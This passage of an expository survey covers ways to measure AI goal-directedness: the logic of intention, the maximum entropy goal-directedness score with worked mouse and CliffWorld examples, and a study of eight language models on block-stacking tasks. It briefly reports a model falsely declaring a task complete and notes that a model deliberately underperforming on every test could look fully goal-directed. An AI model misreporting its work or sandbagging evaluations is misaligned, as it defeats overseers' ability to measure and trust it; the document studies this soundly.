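The solution in *Hyperintensional Intention* is to treat decision problems as objects with no internal structure, instead of building them out of possible worlds. A separate list records which problems each simple proposition would help solve. Two problems can be combined into a larger one, and whatever helps solve a problem also helps solve any larger problem that contains it. A compound of p and q helps solve a problem only if p and q both do. An agent then intends p if p both is true in every world where she gets what she intends and helps solve the problem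 she faces.

Khaitovich and Özgün need only one possible world to show that equivalent goals can differ in this logic. Let p and q both be true in that world, and let there be three problems:

| Problem | Does p help to solve it? | Does q help to solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No |
| b | No | Yes |
| c (a and b combined) | Yes | Yes |

Since there is only one world, p and q are true in exactly the same worlds and so count as necessarily equivalent. An agent who faces problem a intends p but not q. If the same agent faced problem c, it would intend both. For the taxpayer, problem a might be whether to pay and problem b how to spend the revenue, and she faces only a.

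The proof shows that the logic is consistent, but it can't show that anyone actually has such an intention, because the entries in the table are stipulated and Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control for later work.

They keep a restricted closure principle, on which anyone who intends p also intends q if q follows necessarily from p and helps to solve the agent's problem. They also keep the rules that nobody intends both a proposition and its negation, and that anyone who intends p and intends q also intends "p and q". The last rule has critics. Beddor and Goldstein mention a skier who intends to visit each of fifteen resorts in a winter but knows that she often plans too much, so it isn't clear that she intends to visit all fifteen.

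Even this logic treats many rewordings as one goal. If two equivalent sentences contain the same simple propositions, they help to solve the same problems, so an agent intends both or neither. For example, an agent that intends to get "the cheese and the olives" also intends to get "the olives and the cheese". "The cheese, whether or not it is raining" adds a proposition about rain, so it can count as a different goal from "the cheese". Whoever intends the longer version must also intend the cheese, but someone who intends the cheese may never have considered the rain.

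### What a utility function can distinguish

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, like any score that takes a goal as a utility function, does not make these fine distinctions. If every yes-or-no goal is worth 1 when achieved and 0 otherwise, goals that are true in the same outcomes have the same utility function and therefore the same score, as the mouse's goals do in the original maze. Such a score is closed under equivalence within its model, so it also gives the same result for goals that are equivalent only because the model leaves out the outcomes that would distinguish them.

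The score isn't closed under entailment. Cheese entails food, but a model that includes a heap of grain gives the two goals different utility functions, and a mouse may score highly on one and poorly on the other. The table compares the three approaches, treating each temperature as a simple sentence:

| First goal | Second goal | Utility function | Beddor and Goldstein | Khaitovich and Özgün |
|---|---|---|---|---|
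| The cheese and the olives | The olives and the cheese | Same | Same | Same |
| 20 °C | 68 °F | Same | Same | Can differ |
| The cheese | The cheese, whether or not it is raining | Same | Can differ | Can differ |
| The cheese | Food | Different | Can differ | Can differ |

Utility functions handle the original dentist case well if the model includes enough outcomes. Suppose it has only two, a painful filling and no filling with no pain. "Get the filling" and "feel pain" then have the same utility function, and a patient keeping her appointment is equally good evidence for both. If the evaluator adds a painless filling, the functions differ, and the patient's reaction to an anaesthetic can help show which goal she has.

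The same remedy works for a harder example. A pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill the civilians nearby. Beddor and Goldstein discuss a theory of desire on which an agent wants p if the expected utility given p is higher than the expected utility given not-p. Suppose the pilot values the destruction of the factory at +10 and the deaths at −4, and believes that the civilians will die if and only if someone bombs the factory. His expected utility is 6 given that they die and 0 given that they don't, so on this theory he wants them to die. Beddor and Goldstein count this against the theory. But his utility function gives their deaths a value of −4, and the unwelcome result arises only because the model is limited to the two outcomes he thinks possible. If the model also includes bombing without deaths, which has a value of 10, his utility function ranks that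 outcome above the other two.

### The case for ignoring finer differences

Suppose p and q are true in exactly the same possible outcomes. Any action that makes p more likely then makes q more likely by the same amount, under any circumstances and any intervention. Two systems with the same beliefs and abilities, one choosing its actions to bring about p and the other to bring about q, would have the same reasons for every choice. If we only want to predict what a system will do when its circumstances change, it doesn't matter which of the two it is pursuing. Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire leads to the same conclusion, because the same actions would produce p and q.

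Counting these rewordings as the same goal is also practical, because any goal can be reworded endlessly. For example, a mouse's goal could be described as getting the cheese whether or not it is raining, or whether or not it is Tuesday. If a measure could give these descriptions different scores, its results would depend on the evaluator's phrasing. That would be like a thermometer showing one room as warmer in Celsius and the other as warmer in Fahrenheit.

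One objection to the coarse view is that equivalent goals can lead to different behaviour in an agent who doesn't know they are equivalent. A clerk on his first day might find the ticket marked (2;13) at once, but have to look up the train that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. A defender of the coarse view can reply that the clerk lacks a belief about the tickets, not a goal. That seems right, but the clerk thinks the train for (2;13) might leave at some other time, and nobody can describe his mistake without including that possibility. So the outcomes in the model should include those that the system wrongly believes possible, as well as those that could really happen.

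In the cases that Khaitovich and Özgün describe, the agent knows that p is true exactly when q is. It will therefore act the same way whichever one it intends, so behaviour alone may never reveal which it is, and this is a drawback of the finer standard. In their logic, the difference between the two intentions lies in which decision problem the agent faces. To find that out, an evaluator would need the agent's own account, a record of its deliberation, or evidence about its internal states, and only the last of these is available for a mouse.

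### Goals, attention, control or wording

It is worth checking whether the three cases really involve two goals.

The patient with the dental disease would surely accept a treatment with an 80% chance of saving his teeth. His goal is to keep his teeth, and 50% is only the best chance available. Neither description states that goal, so the two seem to differ only in wording. Khaitovich and Özgün note that similar examples appear in research on framing effects, where people respond differently to two descriptions of the same prospect.

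They explain the case by control, arguing that the patient can lower the risk but can't do anything about the 50% that remains. However, the risk he can't avoid is one of *at least* 50%, which he faces with or without the treatment. He can avoid a risk of *exactly* 50% by refusing the treatment and accepting the certain loss of his teeth. Only the exact risk is equivalent to a 50% chance of saving them, and he has as much control over that risk as over that chance.

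The taxpayer's case is similar. She can't stop the monarch from spending her taxes on ceremonies once she has paid them, but she can prevent this by not paying. Her case does involve a difference in goals, though. The two propositions are equivalent only in worlds where the monarch follows the custom, so the difference would show up in a larger model that included other worlds. If the monarch announced that he would spend the money on roads instead, she would still pay.

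Khaitovich and Özgün mention a better reply but don't develop it. On some recent accounts, an agent controls an outcome only if her actions are central to explaining it. The citizen's decision explains why she paid, but the explanation of the ceremonies centres on the monarch. Explanations can also differ between propositions that are equivalent in every possible world. For example, the fact that grass is green explains why it is true that grass is green, but not the other way round. If intention depends on control, and control depends on explanation, then intention could be as fine-grained as explanation. This argument doesn't rely on a local custom, but it concerns what we can attribute to the agent more than what the agent will do.

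The clerk's case is mainly about what he attends to. If the railway moved (2;13) to platform 1 without changing its code, he would presumably still hand over the ticket with the code the customer asked for. If the code only means "platform 2 at 13:00", the railway couldn't make that change, and the only remaining difference is what he had in mind.

One way to test whether two goals differ is to imagine that only one is achieved and ask whether the agent has failed. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* applies this test to someone who is certain that her action will kill. If nobody dies and her action hasn't failed, she didn't intend the deaths. Beddor and Goldstein use a similar test on Ana, who intends to buy a dog and knows that dogs are mammals. She buys a beagle, then learns that biologists have reclassified dogs as furry birds. It isn't obvious that any of her intentions was frustrated.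 But these tests can't distinguish two goals that are equivalent in every situation, and a utility function over a large enough set of outcomes can distinguish any goals that the tests can.

### Choosing a standard

The coarse standard is enough for predicting outcomes. Two statements express the same goal if no outcome that could happen, or that the system believes could happen, makes one true and the other false. Before treating two goals as equivalent, the evaluator should check that they don't coincide only because of a custom, a timetable or a gap in the model.

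To judge responsibility, we may want to know whether someone aimed at a harm or only foresaw it, which we can often work out from a model with enough outcomes. We may also want to know under what description she chose the action, and the model can't show that. Not every judgement of responsibility depends on intention in the narrow sense. As *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* recounts, Jeremy Bentham distinguished direct from "oblique" intention, and some lawyers and philosophers count expected side effects as intended.

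Everyday language is an unreliable guide here. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a company chairman who starts a programme purely to make money, knowing it will have a side effect he doesn't care about. Whether people say he caused the side effect intentionally depends partly on whether it is morally good or bad. An evaluator who asks people whether a system harmed someone "intentionally" may therefore learn as much about their view of the harm as about the system's goal.

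Whether a reworded instruction counts as the same goal depends on whether the instruction governs only the result or also the method. If a manager tells the clerk to issue a ticket for (2;13), he complies by handing over that ticket, however he thinks of it. If she tells him to go by the code alone and ignore platforms and times, he disobeys her if he first translates the code into a platform and a time, even though the customer gets the same ticket. She would have to find out how he chose the ticket to detect this.

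## Computing a score for one stated goal

A mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five is probably after the cheese, but a mouse that goes there every time gives better evidence of that goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) quantifies this difference by comparing predictions based on a goal with predictions based on chance.

To predict behaviour from a goal, MacDermott and colleagues can't assume that the system pursues it perfectly, because a single wrong turn would then refute the hypothesis. They allow for every level of success instead:

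1. Find every average utility that some policy could achieve. If the mouse gets +1 for obtaining the cheese and −1 for missing it, this is every number from −1 to +1.
2. For each of these levels, take the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Out of all those policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability.

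"Most random" means having the highest entropy. A policy's entropy is the average value of −log p, where p is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took. A high-entropy policy is hard to predict, so the evaluator assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and level of success by choosing the most random one.

For example, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It could achieve this by going to the cheese with probability 0.8 whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which has an entropy of 0.50. It could also go to the cheese every time the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time when the cheese is on the right, which has an entropy of 0.34. Wanting the cheese is no reason to do better on the left, so the first policy is the one that represents the goal.

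Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the system's actual choices. It is 0 for a prediction that is always certain and right, and negative otherwise. In symbols, with π for the observed policy, π* for a candidate prediction and |D| for the number of actions available at decision D:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

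The sum covers all of the system's decisions, and E_π means the average when the system follows its actual policy. An evaluator who has only a record of the system's behaviour can average over the record instead.

### Scoring the mouse

When there is only one decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

π*(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the policy chooses at random. As β rises, the policy favours the better actions more strongly, and if β is negative, it favours the worse ones.

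For the mouse, moving towards the cheese is worth 1 and moving away is worth −1, so the predicted probability of moving towards it is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The prediction then matches the mouse exactly, and its accuracy is:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess has an accuracy of log ½ = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the accuracy is 0 and the score is 0.69.

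The mouse that does better on the left also scores 0.19. Its behaviour is easier to predict than the even-handed mouse's, but only for someone who knows about its habit, which can't be inferred from the goal of getting the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Because MEG is logarithmic, it can be converted into odds. Suppose an observer compares the hypothesis "goes to the cheese with probability 0.8" with "chooses at random". If the first is true, ten trials will typically multiply the odds in its favour by about 7, because e^(10 × 0.19) ≈ 7. Ten trials with the perfect mouse would multiply the odds in favour of "always goes to the cheese" by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

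### What changes the score and what doesn't

Multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the score. It shouldn't, because the particular numbers mean little. If the mouse's utilities are 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the best β is halved and the predicted policy stays the same.

A simpler method would fix β at 1, but this would wrongly make the accuracy depend on the scale of the utilities. It would predict that the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.88 under the original utilities and 0.98 under the doubled ones. For the perfect mouse, the accuracy would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem keener on the cheese only because the evaluator had written larger numbers. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the accuracy would instead fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a uniform guess.

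The score is never negative, because the evaluator can always choose a uniform guess as its prediction. Its upper limit is the sum of log |D| over all decisions, and a policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal one. The limit is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 6.9 for ten such choices. A score of 3 is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many decisions the system made and how many options it had.

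MEG also scores avoiding an outcome the same as seeking it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, with β = −log 2, and one that always moves away scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the policy's results are to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who objects could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. An evaluator who keeps the unsigned score should at least report whether β was positive.

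### Tasks with many steps

Most tasks involve a series of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the system observes the current state at each step, and the next state depends only on this state and the system's action. The evaluator again looks for the most random policy at each level of success, but must now account for later choices when valuing earlier ones.

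The method for doing this, soft value iteration, starts from the last step, where the value of an action is just its expected utility. It then works backwards. The value of an action at step t is the expected value of:

U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1})

U_t is the utility at that step, Q_{t+1} is the value of an action at the next step, and the sum covers all the actions available then. An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm term, which also rewards randomness in the next choice. Suppose the mouse next chooses between actions worth 1 and −1, with β = log 2. The best action is worth 1, but the formula gives 1.32, of which 0.60 is the average utility and 0.72 is the entropy (0.50) divided by β. Because of this entropy term, the method produces the most random policy for a given level of success rather than the best policy.

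The full algorithm is:

1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Use soft value iteration to find the value of each action, and from these values work out the predicted policy.
3. Subtract the average utility of the predicted policy from that of the observed policy.
4. Add a fixed multiple of the difference to β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until β stops changing, then compute the score.

If the system earns more than predicted, the evaluator has underestimated its rationality and raises β. MacDermott and colleagues show that the difference in step 3 equals the slope of the accuracy with respect to β. The accuracy has only one peak, so following the slope upward leads to the best β.

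For the mouse, we can start at β = 0 and use 1 as the multiple in step 4. The predicted average utility is 0 and the real one is 0.6, so β becomes 0.6. The prediction is now 0.54, so β rises by 0.06. The next prediction is 0.58, which brings β to 0.68, close to log 2. With the perfect mouse, β would keep rising forever, but the score would approach 0.69.

### Increasingly random policies in CliffWorld

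MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithm in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it one extra square up. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

The researchers took policies that choose a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. They scored each one against the environment's own rewards:

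| ε | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 |

The scores fall towards 0 as the policies become more random, as they should. MacDermott and colleagues also computed scores for the best-fitting goal in a large class, and these fall too. The slight rise at the end might be numerical error, or the last policy might have done slightly worse than chance, which would count as evidence of a goal if the score is unsigned.

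The size of the first drop is more surprising. A fully optimal policy for the same single goal square scored 37.8 in a companion experiment, so a 10% chance of acting at random removed more than nine tenths of the score. This is probably because MEG's predicted policies make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, as a system pursuing the rewards would, while the experimental policies are as likely to pick a random action beside the cliff as anywhere else. To predict falls from the cliff, the evaluator has to assume a low β, which makes the prediction poor for all the moves that the agent chose well. A robot with a faulty motor might get a low score for the same reason, even if its control program always chose the best action.

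A score also applies only to the situations the system encounters. Two policies that choose different actions only in the starting state can receive very different scores if those actions lead to different parts of the environment.

### What the evaluator needs

An evaluator can run the algorithm without drawing a causal model, so hidden common causes are not a problem. But the evaluator must be able to run other policies in the same environment and measure whatever the utility function depends on. A recording of the mouse is not enough, because the prediction depends on what would have happened if the mouse had turned the other way. These requirements are easy to meet in a simulated grid and much harder to meet for, say, a content recommender with real users.

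The CliffWorld experiments ran on a personal laptop with 24 GB of memory. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may become intractable when the environment has many dimensions. Soft value iteration assigns a value to every action in every state, and the number of states multiplies with each added variable. For larger environments, MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values from samples, which would make the score approximate.

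### When the system cannot affect the outcome

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on odd cases, such as putting the mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is then as good as any other, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive unless it is qualified, because any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence.

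MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero when nothing the system does affects its utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one. The best prediction is therefore the uniform guess, and subtracting the uniform guess's score from itself gives zero. A mouse that always turns left in the empty maze scores 0, and so does one that tosses a coin.

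Rajcic and Søgaard know of this proof, but they point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty maze. So, strictly speaking, the proof shows that all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse isn't directed towards it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replies that a score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. This answers the objection, but it also means that a score of zero doesn't show that a system lacks the goal. Reporting the highest possible score along with the actual one would help, because a mouse that scores 0 out of a possible 0.69 had the chance to show an interest in the cheese and didn't, while a score of 0 out of a possible 0 means that there was no test.

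Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, which they think the proof may already cover. Their harder case replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise the case, since we can describe its two moves as leading to different states with the same utility. The formal condition in the proof is about arrows, and someone might draw one from the mouse's movement to what happens to it. But the score for the goal "end up in the black hole" is zero either way, because both moves have the same expected utility. The score can rise above zero only if the utility function also covers something the mouse can affect, such as how soon it arrives, which would make it a different goal.

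The evaluator's choice of model affects the result more when the system lacks an ability. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but can't tell which side it is on because its nose is blocked. The mouse turns left or right at random and scores 0. If the evaluator's model has an arrow from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement, the highest possible score is 0.69, and the mouse looks indifferent to cheese. If the evaluator removes the arrow, neither turn is better, and the highest possible score is 0. To choose between these models, the evaluator has to know whether the mouse can smell the cheese.

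### Allowing for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build ability into the score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance)

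A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Unlike MEG, the score is negative if the system does worse than chance. A score above 1 would mean the evaluator had underestimated what the system can do.

Suppose two mice both obtain the cheese 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.6. One has a poor sense of smell and identifies the correct side only 80% of the time. It can't do better than 0.6, so its score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The other always knows where the cheese is and could have achieved 1, so its score is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. Both mice have a MEG of 0.19.

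Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could, in theory, deal with the stone and the black hole. It does avoid calling them goal-directed, but it gives them no score. The best possible performance in these cases is the same as random performance, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Having no score may be better than MEG's zero, because nobody could mistake it for a finding of indifference.

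The difficulty is measuring ability separately from effort. Everitt and colleagues do this by breaking a task into parts and testing a language model on each part in isolation. They then calculate how well the model should do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in isolation, and compare this with its actual performance.

### The block-building tests

All the tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model types commands to measure, lift and stack them. Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that repeating them gives a better estimate. For example, averaging four measurements of a 10 cm block cuts the typical error from 1 cm to 0.5 cm.

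| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating heights, picking the best division from a list |
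| Plan and execute | Work out the same division and also build it | The same three, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all of this without being given the heights | All five |

In the two-tower tasks, the environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones. It also has a 20% chance of adding a distracting Wikipedia passage to its normal reply. In one run, a model decided to leave the tallest block on its own but then stacked it on another. After reading a passage about large language models, it declared the task complete, though the shorter of its two towers was 5.1 cm tall and 8.9 cm was possible.

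For information gathering, Everitt and colleagues estimate the best possible performance by simulation:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when its only task was to estimate a height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record their combined height as the baseline.

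The program repeats this simulation 10,000 times. Suppose the blocks are 10, 9, 8 and 6 cm tall, so random pairs average 16.5 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 18.8 cm, they would be 2.3 cm taller than random pairs. If the model's real towers averaged 18.1 cm, they would be 1.6 cm taller, and the model's score would be 1.6 / 2.3, or about 0.7. The other tasks need longer simulations. For cognitive effort, the program draws as many divisions as the model listed, adds the model's typical calculation errors, and picks the division that then looks best, allowing for mistakes in selection.

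Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length, but these kept making up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

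### What the models did

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the margin of error was too large to be sure.

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. The models took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm, too close together for single measurements to rank the blocks reliably. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers. It could measure more carefully, as it did in an information-gathering run with four blocks, where it took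 ten measurements, eight of them of the two most promising blocks, and built the tallest possible tower.

A model could score highly without doing a task well. No model completed "plan and execute" perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built towers as well in the full task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others at the full task, so their scores were lower.

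The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also compared the ranking with two simpler measures. One was how persistently a model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down, and the other was how many measurements it took when asked only for a height. Both gave a similar ranking, except that the Gemini models were out of place on the first and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the second.

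### Unwilling or unable

A low score is meant to show that a model didn't fully use its abilities, but it could have other causes, such as the length of the text. Larger tasks produce more text, and language models often do worse when they have more to keep track of. Everitt and colleagues tested this by guiding Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when given the whole task at once, so the length of the text was not the main cause.

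A model might pass this check and still have difficulty combining the subtasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, concludes that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole, and that agents often fail overall even when they get most steps right. If organising one's own work is a separate ability, a model that lacks it will score low however hard it tries. The check would miss this, because leading the model through the subtasks does the organising for it. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before comparing ways to stack them. In three of the tasks, however, they had to add a hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best.

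Their experiment with encouragement is better evidence that effort matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better on the information-gathering task when they told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Both effects were clearest with five blocks. A sentence of encouragement gives the model no new skill, so inability can't explain all of the original shortfall. But even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its estimated best, and the cause of the remaining gap is unclear.

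The score can also be too high. If a model makes little effort on the subtasks as well, the evaluator will underestimate its abilities and give it too much credit on the full task. A model that deliberately did badly in every test could look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This seldom happened with the larger models, but in some of the missing runs the model may have lost track of its goal.

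### Newer models and related tests

Everitt and colleagues published their scores as charts. Thomas Kwa, in *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 at over 95% and GPT-4 at over 70%. He concludes that the test is mostly saturated, with little room left to distinguish better models. Saturation is compatible with the finding that most models fall short, but it limits what running the same tasks on the much stronger models of late 2026 could show. Kwa adds that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into parts and the results on the parts predict the result on the whole.

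More recent studies use different measures, but some also find that agents are reluctant to gather information. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore an environment, with no task to complete. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, reached only 22.2% and 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks lowered its average to 18.8%.

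*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares what reasoning models said they intended with what they did. Models that expressed a stronger intention to explore did not choose rarer or more novel options, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro when it recommended further measurements and then took none. When the researchers gave a model a tool that estimated uncertainty, its choices began to follow its stated intentions. This suggests that the mismatch was partly due to a lack of ability, since a model can't explore well without knowing what it is uncertain about.

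Persistence may be a poor substitute for a goal-directedness score. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test in which participants could drop their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. GPT-5 also switched less readily than people did, and it completed slightly fewer goals, averaging 36.7 to their 38.6. Such a model might do very well at rebuilding a falling tower. Whether its persistence counts as goal-directed depends on whether the stated goal is to finish the current job or to finish as many jobs as possible.

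*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a propensity as something a model can have too much or too little of, with the best results in a range between the two. Across six families of language models, measures of propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This supports measuring both, as Everitt and colleagues do. Arghal and colleagues also tested their agent's abilities before drawing conclusions about its goals.

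Even after adjusting for ability, a low score can have more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues score only the goal stated in the prompt, and they acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be careless about the height of its tower, or it may be trading some height for speed. In the second case, it could score well below 1 for "build the tallest tower" but 1 for "build a tall tower in few steps".

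## Comparing scores across variants of a goal

Suppose two mice run the maze many times, half the time in the morning and half in the afternoon. The first always goes to the cheese. The second goes to it every morning but tosses a coin in the afternoon. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, gives these scores:

| | "The cheese" | "The cheese before noon" |
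|---|---|---|
| First mouse | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Second mouse | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The first mouse scores only 0.35 for the narrower goal because a mouse that cared only about morning cheese would have no reason to go to it in the afternoon, so that goal can't be used to predict what the mouse does in half of the trials. The scores distinguish the two mice correctly, but only because the evaluator thought of both goals and ran some trials after noon. Sometimes the evaluator has no specific goal to test and has to search for one.

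### The best score over a set of variables

For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues define a score for a set of target variables, the variables that the system may care about. It is the highest MEG that any utility function on those variables achieves:

MEG_T(π) = max over all utility functions U on T of MEG_U(π)

If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try. One assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one assigns higher utility to missing it, and one assigns the same utility to both. All others are rescaled versions of these, and rescaling doesn't change MEG.

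Adding a target variable can never lower the score. The search still includes every utility function on the old targets, because a utility function on the larger set need not depend on the new variable. Splitting "cheese" into "cheddar" and "cream cheese" can't lower the score either, because a utility function can assign both the same value.

If the evaluator adds the time of day as a target, the first mouse's score stays at 0.69 and the second's rises from 0.13 to 0.35. A finer version of a set of targets either ties with the coarser one or scores higher. A tie shows that the extra detail doesn't improve prediction in these trials, but that may be only because the trials never varied it. An evaluator who takes a tie as proof of the coarser goal is relying on a preference for simplicity, not on the scores.

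The finer set may score higher for reasons other than a finer goal. A mouse that always goes to cheese on the left, but goes to cheese on the right only 60% of the time, scores 0.19 if the cheese is the only target. If the side is also a target, the score approaches 0.36, with a utility function that gives far more weight to cheese on the left than to cheese on the right. The mouse may have that preference, or it may have a sore paw that makes right turns difficult.

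Short records make this worse. Suppose a mouse that tosses a coin runs the maze once a day, and the evaluator's model includes the date as something the mouse can see and may care about. A utility function can then reward cheese on days when the mouse happened to find it and penalise cheese on the other days. The mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 on this record, although the supposed goal does not help predict what it will do next week. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing the utility function on one set of trials and computing the score on another.

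Leaving variables out is risky too. Suppose a robot is instructed at random to fetch either a red block or a blue one, and always obeys. If the block's colour is the only target, the robot scores 0, because it fetches each colour half the time. If the instruction is also a target, the robot scores 0.69. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the targets can include things the system doesn't influence, and for a system that follows instructions, they need to include such things.

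### Four sizes of goal in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues compared wider and narrower goals in CliffWorld, a windy grid where an agent has to reach the top right corner without going over the cliff. They extended the goal from one square to two, three and four, along the top row and the last column, and took an optimal policy for each version. They scored each policy against its own rewards (the known goal), then searched for the utility function over squares that best fitted the policy (the unknown goal). They searched by adjusting a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and averaged the scores over several random starting points.

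| Goal squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Unknown goal | 34.3 ± 2.6 | 32.1 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies are optimal, but the known-goal score falls by half between one goal square and four. With more goal squares, more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The small rise at the end may occur because each column involves a different policy as well as a different goal. It can't be random noise, because the known-goal calculation has no random element.

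The unknown-goal score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues mapped where the agent spent its time and found that, even with four goal squares, it consistently went to the same part of the region. It would have done just as well if only the nearest squares had counted. Fewer policies do well on that narrower goal, so it predicts the agent's behaviour better, although the policy was optimal for the wider one.

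The same thing can happen in the mouse's maze. Suppose there are identical pieces of cheese at both ends and the mouse always goes left. If its goal is to get either piece, both moves are equally good, so this goal predicts a coin toss and scores 0. The goal of getting the piece on the left scores 0.69. But a mouse that doesn't care which piece it gets may still go left out of habit. The evaluator could test for this by removing the piece on the left.

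In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the best-fitting goal scores 16.5 higher than the real one, so a single run would typically favour it by about 15 million to one. These odds compare how well the two goals predict what the agent does on this grid. The best-fitting goal is narrower than the real one, and would be a poor guide to what the agent would do if somebody blocked the nearest squares.

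Imperfect policies can widen the gap. For the CliffWorld policy that acts at random 10% of the time, the environment's own rewards score 2.4 and the best-fitting goal scores 26.1, so an evaluator who accepted the highest-scoring goal would have rejected the real one. The search for the best-fitting goal could make the penalty for the cliff smaller than it really is, which probably suits an agent that makes mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

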